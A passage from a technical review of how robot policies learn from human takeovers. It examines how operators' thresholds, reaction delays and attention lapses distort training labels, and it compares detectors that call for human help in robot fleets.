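Spencer and colleagues tested how the threshold affects learning by varying B_E for their simulated driver from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lenient). After 200 steps of driving, the car had learned best from a driver between these extremes. A strict driver does more work and prevents the car from making mistakes, so the data contain few states where the car needs help. A very lenient driver gives the car too few corrections to learn from. Spencer and colleagues conclude that some patience helps, but they tested one simulated car with one cost function, which isn't enough to choose a threshold for a fleet.

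The same study also tested an inconsistent operator, a neural network that decided when to take over a simulated racing car and what to do next. The car was learning to steer from small images. The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so EIL's data had wrong labels on both good and bad states. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving.

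HG-DAgger doesn't use the good and bad labels, so wrong labels alone cannot explain why it stopped improving. The network that timed the takeovers also supplied the corrective actions, which may have been just as erratic. The test shows that more data from an inconsistent operator may not help, but it doesn't show which kind of inconsistency is responsible. With their real car, Spencer and colleagues avoided the problem by training the human supervisor to take over at about the same level of danger each time.

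### Two operators, equally good robots

An invented example shows how different takeover thresholds distort the labels. Operators A and B each supervise a group of identical robots for 2,000 short stretches of work, and 5% of each operator's stretches contain an error. A takes over in 90% of the stretches with an error and 10% of those without, while B takes over in 50% and 1%, respectively.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
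|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the 100 bad stretches | 90 | 50 |
| Takeovers in the 1,900 good stretches | 190 | 19 |
| All takeovers | 280 | 69 |
| Takeovers that mark an error | 32% | 72% |
| Errors among uncorrected stretches | 10 of 1,720 (0.6%) | 50 of 1,931 (2.6%) |

A's robots look four times worse than B's when judged by takeovers, although they are equally good. Most of A's takeovers do not mark errors, because A takes over unnecessarily in 10% of good stretches, and good stretches are so common that these takeovers outnumber the ones that catch errors. B's takeovers are much more reliable failure labels, but B's uncorrected stretches contain over four times as many errors per stretch as A's. If the fleet pools the two logs, A supplies 80% of the takeovers, and only 40% of all takeovers mark an error.

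A and B are almost equally good at telling bad stretches from good ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate judgement from caution, measures this ability as z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of bad stretches in which the person takes over, f is the same share for good stretches, and z is the inverse of Φ. This gives 2.56 for A and 2.33 for B. A and B differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they take over.

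### What could repair the labels?

One remedy is to estimate each operator's h and f and correct for them. If t is an operator's takeover rate, the true error rate is

p = (t − f) / (h − f).

For A this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, and for B (0.0345 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.05, so the two groups of robots again have the same value.

To estimate h and f, the fleet needs stretches whose outcome without a takeover is known. It could show every operator the same recorded runs, much as Jiang and colleagues did in their tunnel study. But a small mistake in f can greatly change the estimated error rate. If A's true f were 12%, the same takeover rate would imply an error rate of 2.6% instead of 5%. B takes over in only one good stretch in a hundred, so measuring B's f would require many hundreds of recordings. The tunnel results also suggest that thresholds measured on one task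 may not hold on another.

In training, the penalty for a takeover could depend on the operator. A takeover by B would count for 0.72 and one by A for 0.32. The penalties would then be right on average, but they would not identify which of A's takeovers were unnecessary. MILE could also use a separate c for each operator, although Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by task. Both approaches require the log to record who was supervising.

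Shared rules, set before data collection, are meant to make operators' thresholds for taking over more alike. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well training converged, so it includes a written procedure. Operators complete the first three to five episodes themselves. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they leave it alone until time runs out. If it fails five episodes in a row, they control it for the whole next episode.

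The authors admit that operators cannot follow this procedure strictly. If they did, the procedure, which is meant to improve exploration, would make the implicit label wrong. The robot's worst behaviour would end up in uncorrected stretches, and a takeover at the start of an episode would give no information about the steps before it. A rule for labelling would have to name visible signs of trouble, such as a slipping object, and require operators to take over whenever they see one. Even then, the variation that Zhang and colleagues found within one person would remain.

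Rotating operators makes comparisons between robots fairer. If A and B each supervise both groups for half of the time, both groups have an expected takeover rate of 8.7%, and neither looks worse because of its operator. The assignment should be random, or at least unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Rotation also shows how strict each operator is relative to the others, because they supervise the same robots. But it doesn't improve the labels, and 40% of the pooled takeovers still mark errors. Similar behaviour on one robot also gets a takeover on some shifts and none on others, which may limit learning if the method ignores who was on duty.

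Zhang and colleagues model this variation in the value function. Their method, GAINS, adds a reward of 10 for success to a penalty like RLIF's. An ordinary value function would average over the cases with and without a takeover, but GAINS learns quantiles of the possible total rewards for each action. While exploring, the robot compares several actions and picks the one with the best average over its lowest quantiles, so it avoids actions that sometimes lead to a takeover. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, but it also changed the training loss and discarded the highest value estimates, so handling inconsistent timing may not account for all of the gain. Avoiding these actions could also be a drawback in a fleet with an operator like A, because a harmless action that A often interrupts looks as risky as one that sometimes fails.

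## What does a late takeover mislabel?

Operators take over some time after a failure begins, even when they agree on when a robot is failing. The robot's first bad steps can therefore fall outside the pre-takeover window and be labeled "acceptable". A longer window catches more of these steps but can also mark sound steps as bad.

### Where the delay comes from

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as a series of stages. The driver perceives a signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet into position, and then steers or brakes. The paper cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another activity to the controls than to perceive and process the signal.

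Operators may also wait on purpose. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that people supervising simulated cars sometimes did not react in time, and at other times watched the car slowly go wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

Under the written procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, operators are supposed to leave a badly off-course robot alone. If people take over because progress has stalled, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, they first have to watch long enough to notice it.

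In the bottle example, the six-second delay might consist of two seconds when the slip is too small to see, three when the operator hopes the grip will hold, and one when the operator reaches for the controls. Better controls would shorten only the time spent reaching for them.

### Takeover times in driving

Driving researchers have measured takeover times more often than anyone else. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and takeover times varied more within conditions that had longer averages.

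The bottle robot runs at five steps per second, so 2.72 seconds is about 14 steps, and a 15-step window would suit the average driver in these studies.

The most reliable comparisons come from studies that changed one condition and kept the rest the same:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
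| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |

The first row suggests that people do not always take over as fast as they can. When they have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their position first. Age had no consistent effect, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times largely reflect motivation rather than physical limits.

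In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car issued a takeover request, such as a beep or a vibration. A request prompts the driver to act and gives researchers an exact starting time. Without one, the driver has to notice the problem while the system keeps driving. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure and notes that most research has covered requested takeovers. Under human-gated control, every robot failure is silent unless the robot has a separate alarm.

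The size of the difference between prompted and unprompted takeovers is uncertain. The reduction of 0.58 seconds is about a fifth of the average takeover time, while a newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates alerts with times 64.7% shorter. A simple comparison across all studies in the older data is misleading. It gives a longer average with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but the studies with requests mostly involved higher levels of automation, at which drivers take longer to respond.

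The 2.72-second average is probably too low for a robot fleet. It leaves out participants who never reacted, and even the unprompted studies measured reaction time from a definite event on the road. A slightly off-centre grip gives the operator no such event to react to.

### Gradual errors and longer delays

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured unprompted takeovers in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. A simulated car steered itself around a bend until the software added a constant error to the steering without warning. Drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The team varied the size of the error, which changed the time T the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted.

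The average reaction time in their fitted model works out as

reaction time ≈ 0.64 T − 0.33 seconds.

When an error would have taken the car off the road in three seconds, people took over after about 1.6 seconds. When they had six seconds, they took over after about 3.5. In about 14% of trials, the drive ended before the person took over.

This is a problem for any fixed window. If robot operators behave in the same way, a window that suits a sudden drop is too short for a slow slip, and one long enough for a slow slip also includes sound steps before a sudden drop. Setting a separate window for each operator would not help much. Differences among a single driver's responses accounted for about 61% of the predicted variation, and differences between drivers for about 35%. The sample was fairly small, so these shares are approximate.

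### Three windows on the example log

In the bottle example, the slip lasts from step 170 to step 199 and the operator takes over at step 200. The length of the window determines which steps get the wrong label:

| Window | Steps marked bad | Slip steps marked acceptable | Sound steps marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 185–199 | 15 (170–184) | 0 |
| 30 steps | 170–199 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 steps | 140–199 | 0 | 30 (140–169) |

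The 30-step window labels this episode correctly only because it equals the delay. Across several takeovers, even a window equal to the average delay can mislabel many steps. Suppose three takeovers have delays of 5, 15 and 70 steps, which average 30. A 30-step window marks 90 steps as bad, but only 50 of them belong to an error. It also misses the first 40 steps of the error before the slowest takeover.

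The harm this does depends on the training method. Sirius only drops the steps in the window, so a window that is too long removes some sound training data, and one that is too short leaves part of the error for the policy to learn. A window that is too long is therefore safer for Sirius, as long as the log has plenty of similar sound steps elsewhere.

EIL learns from the good labels as well as the bad ones, so both mistakes affect it. With a 60-step window, it learns to avoid 30 steps of normal work. With a 15-step window, it learns that the first half of the slip is acceptable. If the slipping bottle looks the same at step 175 as at step 190, EIL then gets both labels for the same situation. One loss pushes the cost down to B, the threshold between good and bad, and the other pushes it up to B, so their sum is lowest at B.

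### How Sirius and EIL chose 15 steps

Sirius and EIL both use a 15-step window, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues matched the Sirius window to their operator's average reaction time of about two seconds. A window based on the average is too short for slower takeovers, which leave the most bad steps outside it. The ablation compared the 15-step window with no window, so it supports using one but does not show that 15 steps is the right length.

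Spencer and colleagues matched EIL's window to their car's planning horizon instead, because the car had typically been heading for a bad position for about that long before reaching it. This reasoning works for a robot with an explicit plan and a quick, attentive operator, but it would not cover the bottle example, where most of the delay comes from waiting.

EIL can also mark the start of the operator's driving as bad, because the car is still in a bad position when the operator takes over. Spencer and colleagues left this option off because their operator was skilled enough to recover quickly. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a badly chosen window can do much more harm than losing the information in the labels. That loss would be the only harm if, as Spencer and colleagues write, badly chosen windows make EIL gradually more like HG-DAgger, which ignores the good and bad labels.

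### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for operators who often take over late. It replaces the fixed labels in the window with comparisons between whole stretches of driving.

LfDI assumes that the operator judges each step by an internal cost c*(s, a) and adds up the costs of recent steps. The operator takes over at step t if

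Σ c*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed from i = t − w to t.

Here w is the number of past steps that the operator considers, for example 30, and α is the error they will tolerate. A distracted or trusting operator has a higher α and so takes over later. Suppose each step of the bottle's slip adds 0.1 to the error and other steps add nothing. An operator with α = 0.5 takes over after six steps of slipping, and one with α = 2.95 after 30. If the robot threw the bottle, adding 4 in a single step, both would take over at once.

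Mole and colleagues' reaction-time measurements give this trigger some support. Their drivers had more time left before the car would leave the road when they responded to gradual steering errors than when they responded to severe ones. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may treat a small error over a long time like a large error over a short time. But LfDI's sum covers only recent steps, so under this trigger some slow errors never lead to a takeover. In the example, the sum can never exceed 3.1, so an operator with α = 3.5 would let the bottle slip indefinitely.

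A log does not contain α, so LfDI asks the operator to rate each takeover on a four-level scale:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation or a slight slowdown.
2. The robot made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, slowed down a lot, or missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. The robot was in a critical state and would have crashed or failed without immediate help.
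4. The robot had already crashed, or the operator took over but could not prevent the failure.

Zhu and colleagues use a coarse scale because people are poor at estimating exact numbers. Operators can give the ratings straight after each takeover or after all the data have been collected. The scale measures how bad things had become, which is not quite the same as delay. An operator who reacts instantly to a sudden, severe error would still rate it 3. The rating also does not distinguish an operator who noticed late from one who noticed early and chose to wait.

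### From ratings to a cost function

LfDI cuts the log into segments of w steps and compares segments that ended in a takeover with those that did not. If segment i ended in a takeover at level α_i, its total cost must have exceeded α_i. If segment j had no takeover at level α_j, its total cost stayed at or below α_j. So whenever α_i is at least α_j, segment i must have had a higher total cost than segment j.

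A takeover at level 3, where the operator is lenient, therefore ranks as worse than an uncorrected segment at level 1, where the operator is strict. A takeover at level 1 and an uncorrected segment at level 3 cannot be ranked, because the lenient operator may have tolerated something worse than what the strict one interrupted. Fixed labels would still mark that takeover as bad and that uncorrected segment as acceptable.

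A neural network c(s, a) learns the cost of each step from these rankings. If C_i and C_j are the sums of its costs over the two segments, the probability that i is the worse one is

P(i > j) = exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. The ranking loss is −log P(i > j). If C_i is 2 and C_j is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss falls as C_i − C_j increases.

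The rankings cover only whole segments, but they still help locate the error. A firm grip appears in segments with and without takeovers, so giving it a high cost would raise the total cost of both kinds and improve few rankings. A loose grip appears mostly in segments that end in a takeover, so giving it a high cost improves many rankings. LfDI can therefore use a long segment without treating every step in it as bad.

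Rankings alone leave the network too much freedom, so Zhu and colleagues add a second loss. They take an action a* that the operator performed, add random noise ε to it, and train the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise:

L_expert = (c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

The operator's own action should thus cost nothing, and actions should cost more the further they are from it. This assumes that the operator acts well once in control, an assumption that often fails for robot arms and humanoids. The full loss for the network is

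L_cost = β L_rank + L_expert + λ ‖θ‖²,

where β is the weight of the ranking loss L_rank, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

Finally, the policy π trains from scratch on

L_π = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖² + λ_π ‖θ_π‖².

The second term trains the policy to copy the operator and applies only where the operator acted. The first applies everywhere, so the policy can learn to avoid an early mistake even if nobody showed it the right action in that situation. If the learned costs are too high, the policy becomes overcautious.

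### Results with human supervisors

People supervised cars in three tasks in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. Zhu and colleagues gave the supervisors a target level of tolerance that rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. After each takeover, the supervisor reported the level they had actually reached. The termination rate is the share of test runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

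| Task | Measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Termination rate | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| | Distance travelled (simulator units) | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Roundabout | Termination rate | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| | Task completed | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Intersection | Termination rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| | Task completed | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The Highway result is far outside the reported variation, which is 0.06 or less for each termination rate. The Roundabout gains are smaller but still fairly clear. At the Intersection, LfDI lowered the termination rate by only about one standard deviation and did not complete the task more often. Other cars there often crash and block the road, which limits what any policy can achieve. LfDI also had the most takeovers to learn from on Highway, over 2,200.

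EIL did badly on Highway even though Zhu and colleagues adapted it to late takeovers. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the window as good. In the end they marked a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover. The resulting car drove faster than any other in the comparison and crashed or left the road in every run. Zhu and colleagues blame EIL's preference for situations without takeovers, because those situations look safer than they are when operators take over late.

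Part of LfDI's lead on Highway came from extra data, collected in runs that nobody supervised, where every crash automatically received a rating of 4. A fairer comparison leaves out these runs, and LfDI's termination rate was then 0.50, still much better than HG-DAgger's 0.85. Removing the noise-based loss raised the rate to 0.99, so the rankings were not enough by themselves. Averaging over several cost networks lowered the rate to 0.28.

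The quality of the ratings mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings with the target levels, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. LfDI still did better than HG-DAgger with these rough ratings, so it does not need precise ones. But a fleet could easily see a similarly large drop in performance if its operators rated carelessly or were reluctant to admit that they had been late.

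### Do late takeovers also make worse examples?

A late takeover also changes what the operator's own steps demonstrate, so it can harm even HG-DAgger. If an operator takes over just before a car would hit a tree, the policy learns to swerve away from trees but gets no example of correcting the drift that led the car there.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. It is too hard for people to control, so an expert policy did the corrections. The simulated operator took over when the difference between the learner's actions and the expert's had built up far enough. HG-DAgger then trained on three datasets with equal amounts of expert data:

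| Takeover delay in the data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

This is good evidence that delay itself harms learning, because the amount of data was the same and a program timed each takeover. In a separate comparison with only 150 takeovers, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863 on the high-delay data, against 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for EIL. A baseline that learned from direct comparisons of segments came close to LfDI, at 3,739.

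A takeover can also come too early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, argue that a very early takeover uses much of the operator's effort on movements the policy can already make. The Humanoid test does not contradict this, because its operator never took over before an error. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the operator finishes the whole episode after taking over, so an early takeover wastes more effort there than in a fleet where operators hand back control after a few seconds.

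### Estimating the delay in a fleet

LfDI's results all come from simulation, and people supervised only the two-dimensional cars. No test shows whether operators can rate their own delay on a real arm, where a weak grip may be hard to see even on video. Collecting 2,200 ratings at five seconds each would also take about three hours.

*TimelyDAgger* estimates lateness without asking anyone. In this robot-gated method, the robot requests help when the features inside its VLA differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. After each takeover, the software checks the operator's first few actions. If the operator starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the software lowers the threshold for asking. If the policy would have done much the same as the operator, the request probably came too early, and the software raises the threshold.

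A fleet with human-gated control could use the same signs to sort its takeovers. It could use a longer window when the operator reversed the robot's movement, and perhaps no window when the policy and the operator agreed. Checking for agreement would require running the old policy on the stored images. Nobody has shown that this improves the labels, and both signs can be misleading. For example, an operator may reverse a sudden wrong movement immediately, or tighten a loose grip far too late without reversing anything.

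The fleet's operator can also measure the delay by having someone review a sample of takeovers on video and mark where each error began. The longer delays in that sample are a better guide than the average. For a method like Sirius, the window could cover nearly all the delays. For a method that penalises steps, marking only the last few before the takeover as bad and leaving the rest unlabelled is safer. In the bottle example, marking steps 195 to 199 as bad and leaving 170 to 194 unlabelled would produce no wrong labels. However, Zhu and colleagues' version of EIL also kept steps close to a takeover out of the good class, and it still failed in every Highway run.

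## What does an uncorrected stretch show when nobody may have been watching?

A late takeover at least marks an episode as one in which something went wrong. When no takeover comes, nothing in the control flag separates an episode with an error from one without. There are four possible reasons why a stretch went uncorrected:

- The robot did well, so there was nothing to correct.
- The operator saw a flaw, such as a slightly off-centre grip, and tolerated it.
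- The operator was watching but missed the flaw.
- Nobody was looking at that robot.

An uncorrected stretch fully supports the label "acceptable" when the robot worked well. When the operator noticed a flaw but tolerated it, the stretch is acceptable only by that operator's standards, and standards differ between operators. When the operator missed a flaw or nobody was watching, the stretch doesn't support the label at all. EIL would still train on all four kinds of stretch as acceptable behaviour, and Sirius would copy them all with the same weight.

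### Attention lapses

People often miss rare faults in a machine that usually works, especially when they have something else to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this with 40 people in 30-minute sessions on a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures well with both systems.

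A fleet operator is closer to the people with several tasks, and a well-trained policy is closer to the steady automation. But even people who had only one arm to supervise let roughly 3% to 17% of its errors pass in the shape-sorting study described earlier.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which ten participants supervised three simulated arms that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three arms and decided when to take over. With three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. Each method ran for 350 time steps.

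| Method | Who starts a takeover | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

People using HG-DAgger had nothing to do but watch the robots, but the robots completed little more than half as many tasks as with ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to monitor three robots at once, but the study did not count missed errors, so this is a guess. The other two robot-gated methods did no better than HG-DAgger, so the advantage of robot gating depends on a good detector.

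### How many robots can one person supervise?

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) write in *ARMADA* that most systems that learn from takeovers need full-time supervision, which largely limits them to one operator per robot. One operator can handle more robots if they don't have to notice the trouble themselves. Their system runs several robots in parallel and queues requests for help for whichever operator is free. In 20-minute rounds of towel folding, three robots yielded more than twice as much takeover data as one.

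The best-known example of a larger ratio of robots to supervisors is *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors. Each supervisor could help only one robot at a time, so the software ranked the robots by need. The best-performing ranking was based on whether a robot was stuck, how uncertain its policy was, and how likely it was to get stuck soon. This ranking produced up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervision as the alternatives.

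The simulated supervisors were trained policies, and the model assumes that supervisors know every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, so this doesn't show that a person can supervise ten robots. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing a block around a table, the same ranking did best, but only by a small margin.

Ranking creates another kind of uncorrected stretch, in which the software has detected that a robot needs help but every supervisor is busy. At the start of each run, the best-performing method gave stuck robots no priority so that supervisors could spend their time making corrections that would improve the policy. During that period, a stuck robot stood idle with no takeover in its log.

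In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people watch every run of their system, Sirius-Fleet, in the first of three rounds. In the next two, people watched only when the software predicted trouble. Robots and people together succeeded in over 95% of runs, on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks. Five operators took part, and Liu and colleagues call for larger studies of how differences between operators affect such a system.

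Some newer fleets don't need anyone to watch the whole run, because a person judges the result. Wang and colleagues made takeovers optional and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots working without further takeovers raised success on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3% of 120 trials.

That method also uses failed runs. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of each failed run and searches the successful runs for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments of the successful runs. Nobody has to catch the error as it happens, but the policy also copies any flaws in the successful runs.

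### How many errors go uncorrected?

Let p be the share of stretches that contain an error, q the chance that a watching operator catches an error, and w the share of stretches that somebody watches. Assume for now that operators never take over from a robot that is doing well. An error then leads to a takeover with probability wq, and the share of uncorrected stretches that contain an error is

p(1 − wq) / (1 − pwq).

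The numerator is the share of all stretches with an uncorrected error, and the denominator is the share of all stretches without a takeover. In an invented fleet with 2,000 stretches, 5% contain an error and a watching operator catches 80% of errors:

| Stretches watched | Takeovers | Uncorrected stretches | Errors among them | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1,920 | 20 | 1.0% |
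| Half | 40 | 1,960 | 60 | 3.1% |
| A quarter | 20 | 1,980 | 80 | 4.0% |
| A tenth | 8 | 1,992 | 92 | 4.6% |
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |

An operator who divides their attention equally among four robots watches each for a quarter of the time. The absence of a takeover is then only weak evidence that the robot succeeded, because 4% of uncorrected stretches contain a failure, close to the 5% that would if nobody watched at all. Takeovers also fall from 80 to 20, although the robots are no better. A company that gives each operator more robots could easily mistake this drop for progress.

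Whether a 4% error rate matters depends on the training method. A policy that copies the uncorrected stretches still learns mostly from good work. A failure detector trained to tell takeovers from uncorrected stretches is affected more, because 80 of every 100 errors are in its "good" class.

Unnecessary takeovers barely change these shares. If operators also took over in 1% of the good stretches they watched, the first row would still round to 1%. The assumption that errors and attention are unrelated matters more. Operators who focus on the robots with the hardest jobs will catch more errors than the table shows. They will catch fewer if robots tend to fail at the same time, because an operator who is rescuing one robot isn't watching the others.

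### Learning from takeovers and unlabelled stretches

A more cautious approach treats uncorrected stretches as unlabelled and uses a standard machine learning method called learning from positive and unlabelled examples. The "positives" are what the classifier should find, which here are errors. Takeovers supply some known errors, and any other stretch may or may not contain one.

Let x be what the robot's sensors recorded during a stretch. An ordinary classifier can learn how likely a takeover is for a given x, because the log records takeovers. If takeovers happen only when there is an error, and every error has the same chance c of causing one, then

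P(takeover | x) = c · P(error | x).

Dividing the classifier's output by c gives the probability of an error, a correction Charles Elkan and Keith Noto described in 2008. In the fleet where operators watch a quarter of the stretches, c is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If operators take over in 10% of stretches that look a certain way, about half of those stretches contain an error.

The log does not contain c, so it has to be estimated, commonly by averaging the classifier's output over the known positives. This works only if stretches that look like those positives are almost certain to be errors too, which is rarely true when the only sign of trouble is a slightly loose grip.

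The method also needs the labelled errors to be a random sample of all errors. They won't be if some errors are easier to see. Suppose that the fleet's 100 errors are 75 dropped bottles and 25 weak grips:

| | Dropped bottles | Weak grips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Share caught when watched | 96% | 32% | 80% |
| Takeovers, with a quarter of stretches watched | 18 | 2 | 20 |
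| Estimated errors (takeovers ÷ 0.2) | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The estimated total is exactly right, but the method finds only 10 of the 25 weak grips and overestimates the number of drops. Training a policy on these estimates would put the most weight on the errors that operators already catch. As drops became rarer, weak grips would make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Uneven attention causes the same problem, for example when operators watch new robots more closely than old ones. A separate c for each group of robots could correct this if the fleet recorded who was watching which robot. Correcting for visibility is harder, because somebody first has to find the errors that didn't lead to a takeover.

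### Detectors that call the operator

In robot-gated control, software replaces the human monitor and can watch every robot without tiring. These methods differ mainly in what triggers the call for help.

ThriftyDAgger calls when a situation is either unfamiliar or risky. It measures novelty much as HG-DAgger measures doubt, by how far several versions of the policy disagree. To measure risk, it learns a value function Q_goal, which estimates the chance of reaching the goal and counts later success for less. It requests help if

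novelty(s) > δ or 1 − Q_goal(s, π(s)) > β.

The thresholds δ and β depend on how often the operators want calls. If they want calls in about 1% of steps, each threshold is set at the level that 99% of the robot's earlier states stayed below.

On the simulated ring task, the trained policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either trigger lowered the result to 49. But people controlled the robot for about 44 steps per successful training episode, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so part of the improvement may come from having more human data. On a real cable-routing task, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

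When the software has a budget for calling operators, its threshold for a call is relative to other states, not a fixed level of danger. With a 1% budget, most dangerous states get no call if 5% of states are dangerous, and the software still calls an operator if none are. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. An uncorrected stretch from the night shift would then be weaker evidence of good work than an identical one from the day shift.

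Using novelty to find errors also misses those in familiar situations. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from the driving simulator MetaDrive. A car ahead turned sharply and the human supervisor saw a need to take over, but the policy's uncertainty stayed below the threshold. Later, the uncertainty rose above the threshold on a curve that the supervisor trusted the policy to handle.

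The AIM method uses one or two supervised runs to learn when an expert would take over. It trains a value function much as proxy value propagation does, but with the signs reversed, so a high value means the expert would probably take over. The Bellman update lets the robot call the expert before a mistake happens. The robot calls when the current value is higher than the values of 95% of the states in its own driving data.

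With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's policy completed 82% of new MetaDrive routes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. Without the Bellman update, AIM completed 57%. These are averages over five training runs, all of which used a neural network as the expert. In the supervised runs, this network took over whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, which is the rule AIM assumes. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people seem to react more to lost progress, so AIM may predict their takeovers less well.

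*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's situation with a memory of successful runs. Five times a second, the software searches the memory for similar camera images and checks whether the policy's planned movement resembles what the robot did in those runs. It transfers control after two consecutive checks in which the images match too poorly or the movement differs too much. The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations that the policy did not train on.

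They tested the system on seven real tasks with two arms, with 25 trials per task:

| Training | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Two rounds, operator decides when to switch | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds, AutoIntervene decides | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi attribute the difference to operators who kept control after the robot had recovered, which filled the training data with steps the policy could already perform. Their explanation concerns when takeovers end as much as when they start, so the difference is only indirect evidence that AutoIntervene catches more errors than a person does.

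*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the human help as well. A learned scheduler chooses among a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, a program that plans the task step by step, and the policy itself. It estimates the future reward of each option and subtracts a penalty for using help. A person takes over only when the automatic help isn't enough to keep the robot safe.

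Policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.7% of trials across five real tasks, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier methods. A person controlled the robot for only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, one of those earlier methods. But human and automatic interventions together took up 56% of the steps. If a log flagged only human control, more than 99% of the steps would appear to be the policy's own, although the policy controlled the robot for only 44%.

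Lin and colleagues also schedule regular periods without automatic help to measure what the policy can do alone. The policy passes if it makes enough progress compared with a demonstration and stays close to the demonstrated path. After several passes in a row, the periods get longer. These tests give direct evidence about the policy, whereas the absence of a human takeover does not when other software is helping.

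### Blind spots

Under robot-gated control, an uncorrected stretch means that the detector did not trigger a request for help, or that it did and nobody responded. Failures the detector misses are therefore counted among the acceptable stretches.

Tang and Zhi show how large such a gap can be. They moved a box by 5 cm just before the robot tried to open its lid, so that the grasp failed. AutoIntervene called for intervention in time in all ten trials and made no unnecessary calls in ten undisturbed trials. When they removed the check on image similarity, AutoIntervene missed all ten failures because the planned movement still looked normal. In another test they lowered the object, which hardly changed the camera image. A version that did not track progress through the task caught only three of ten failures, while the full system caught all ten. However, a detector that misses a quarter of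 such failures on average could still catch all ten by chance.

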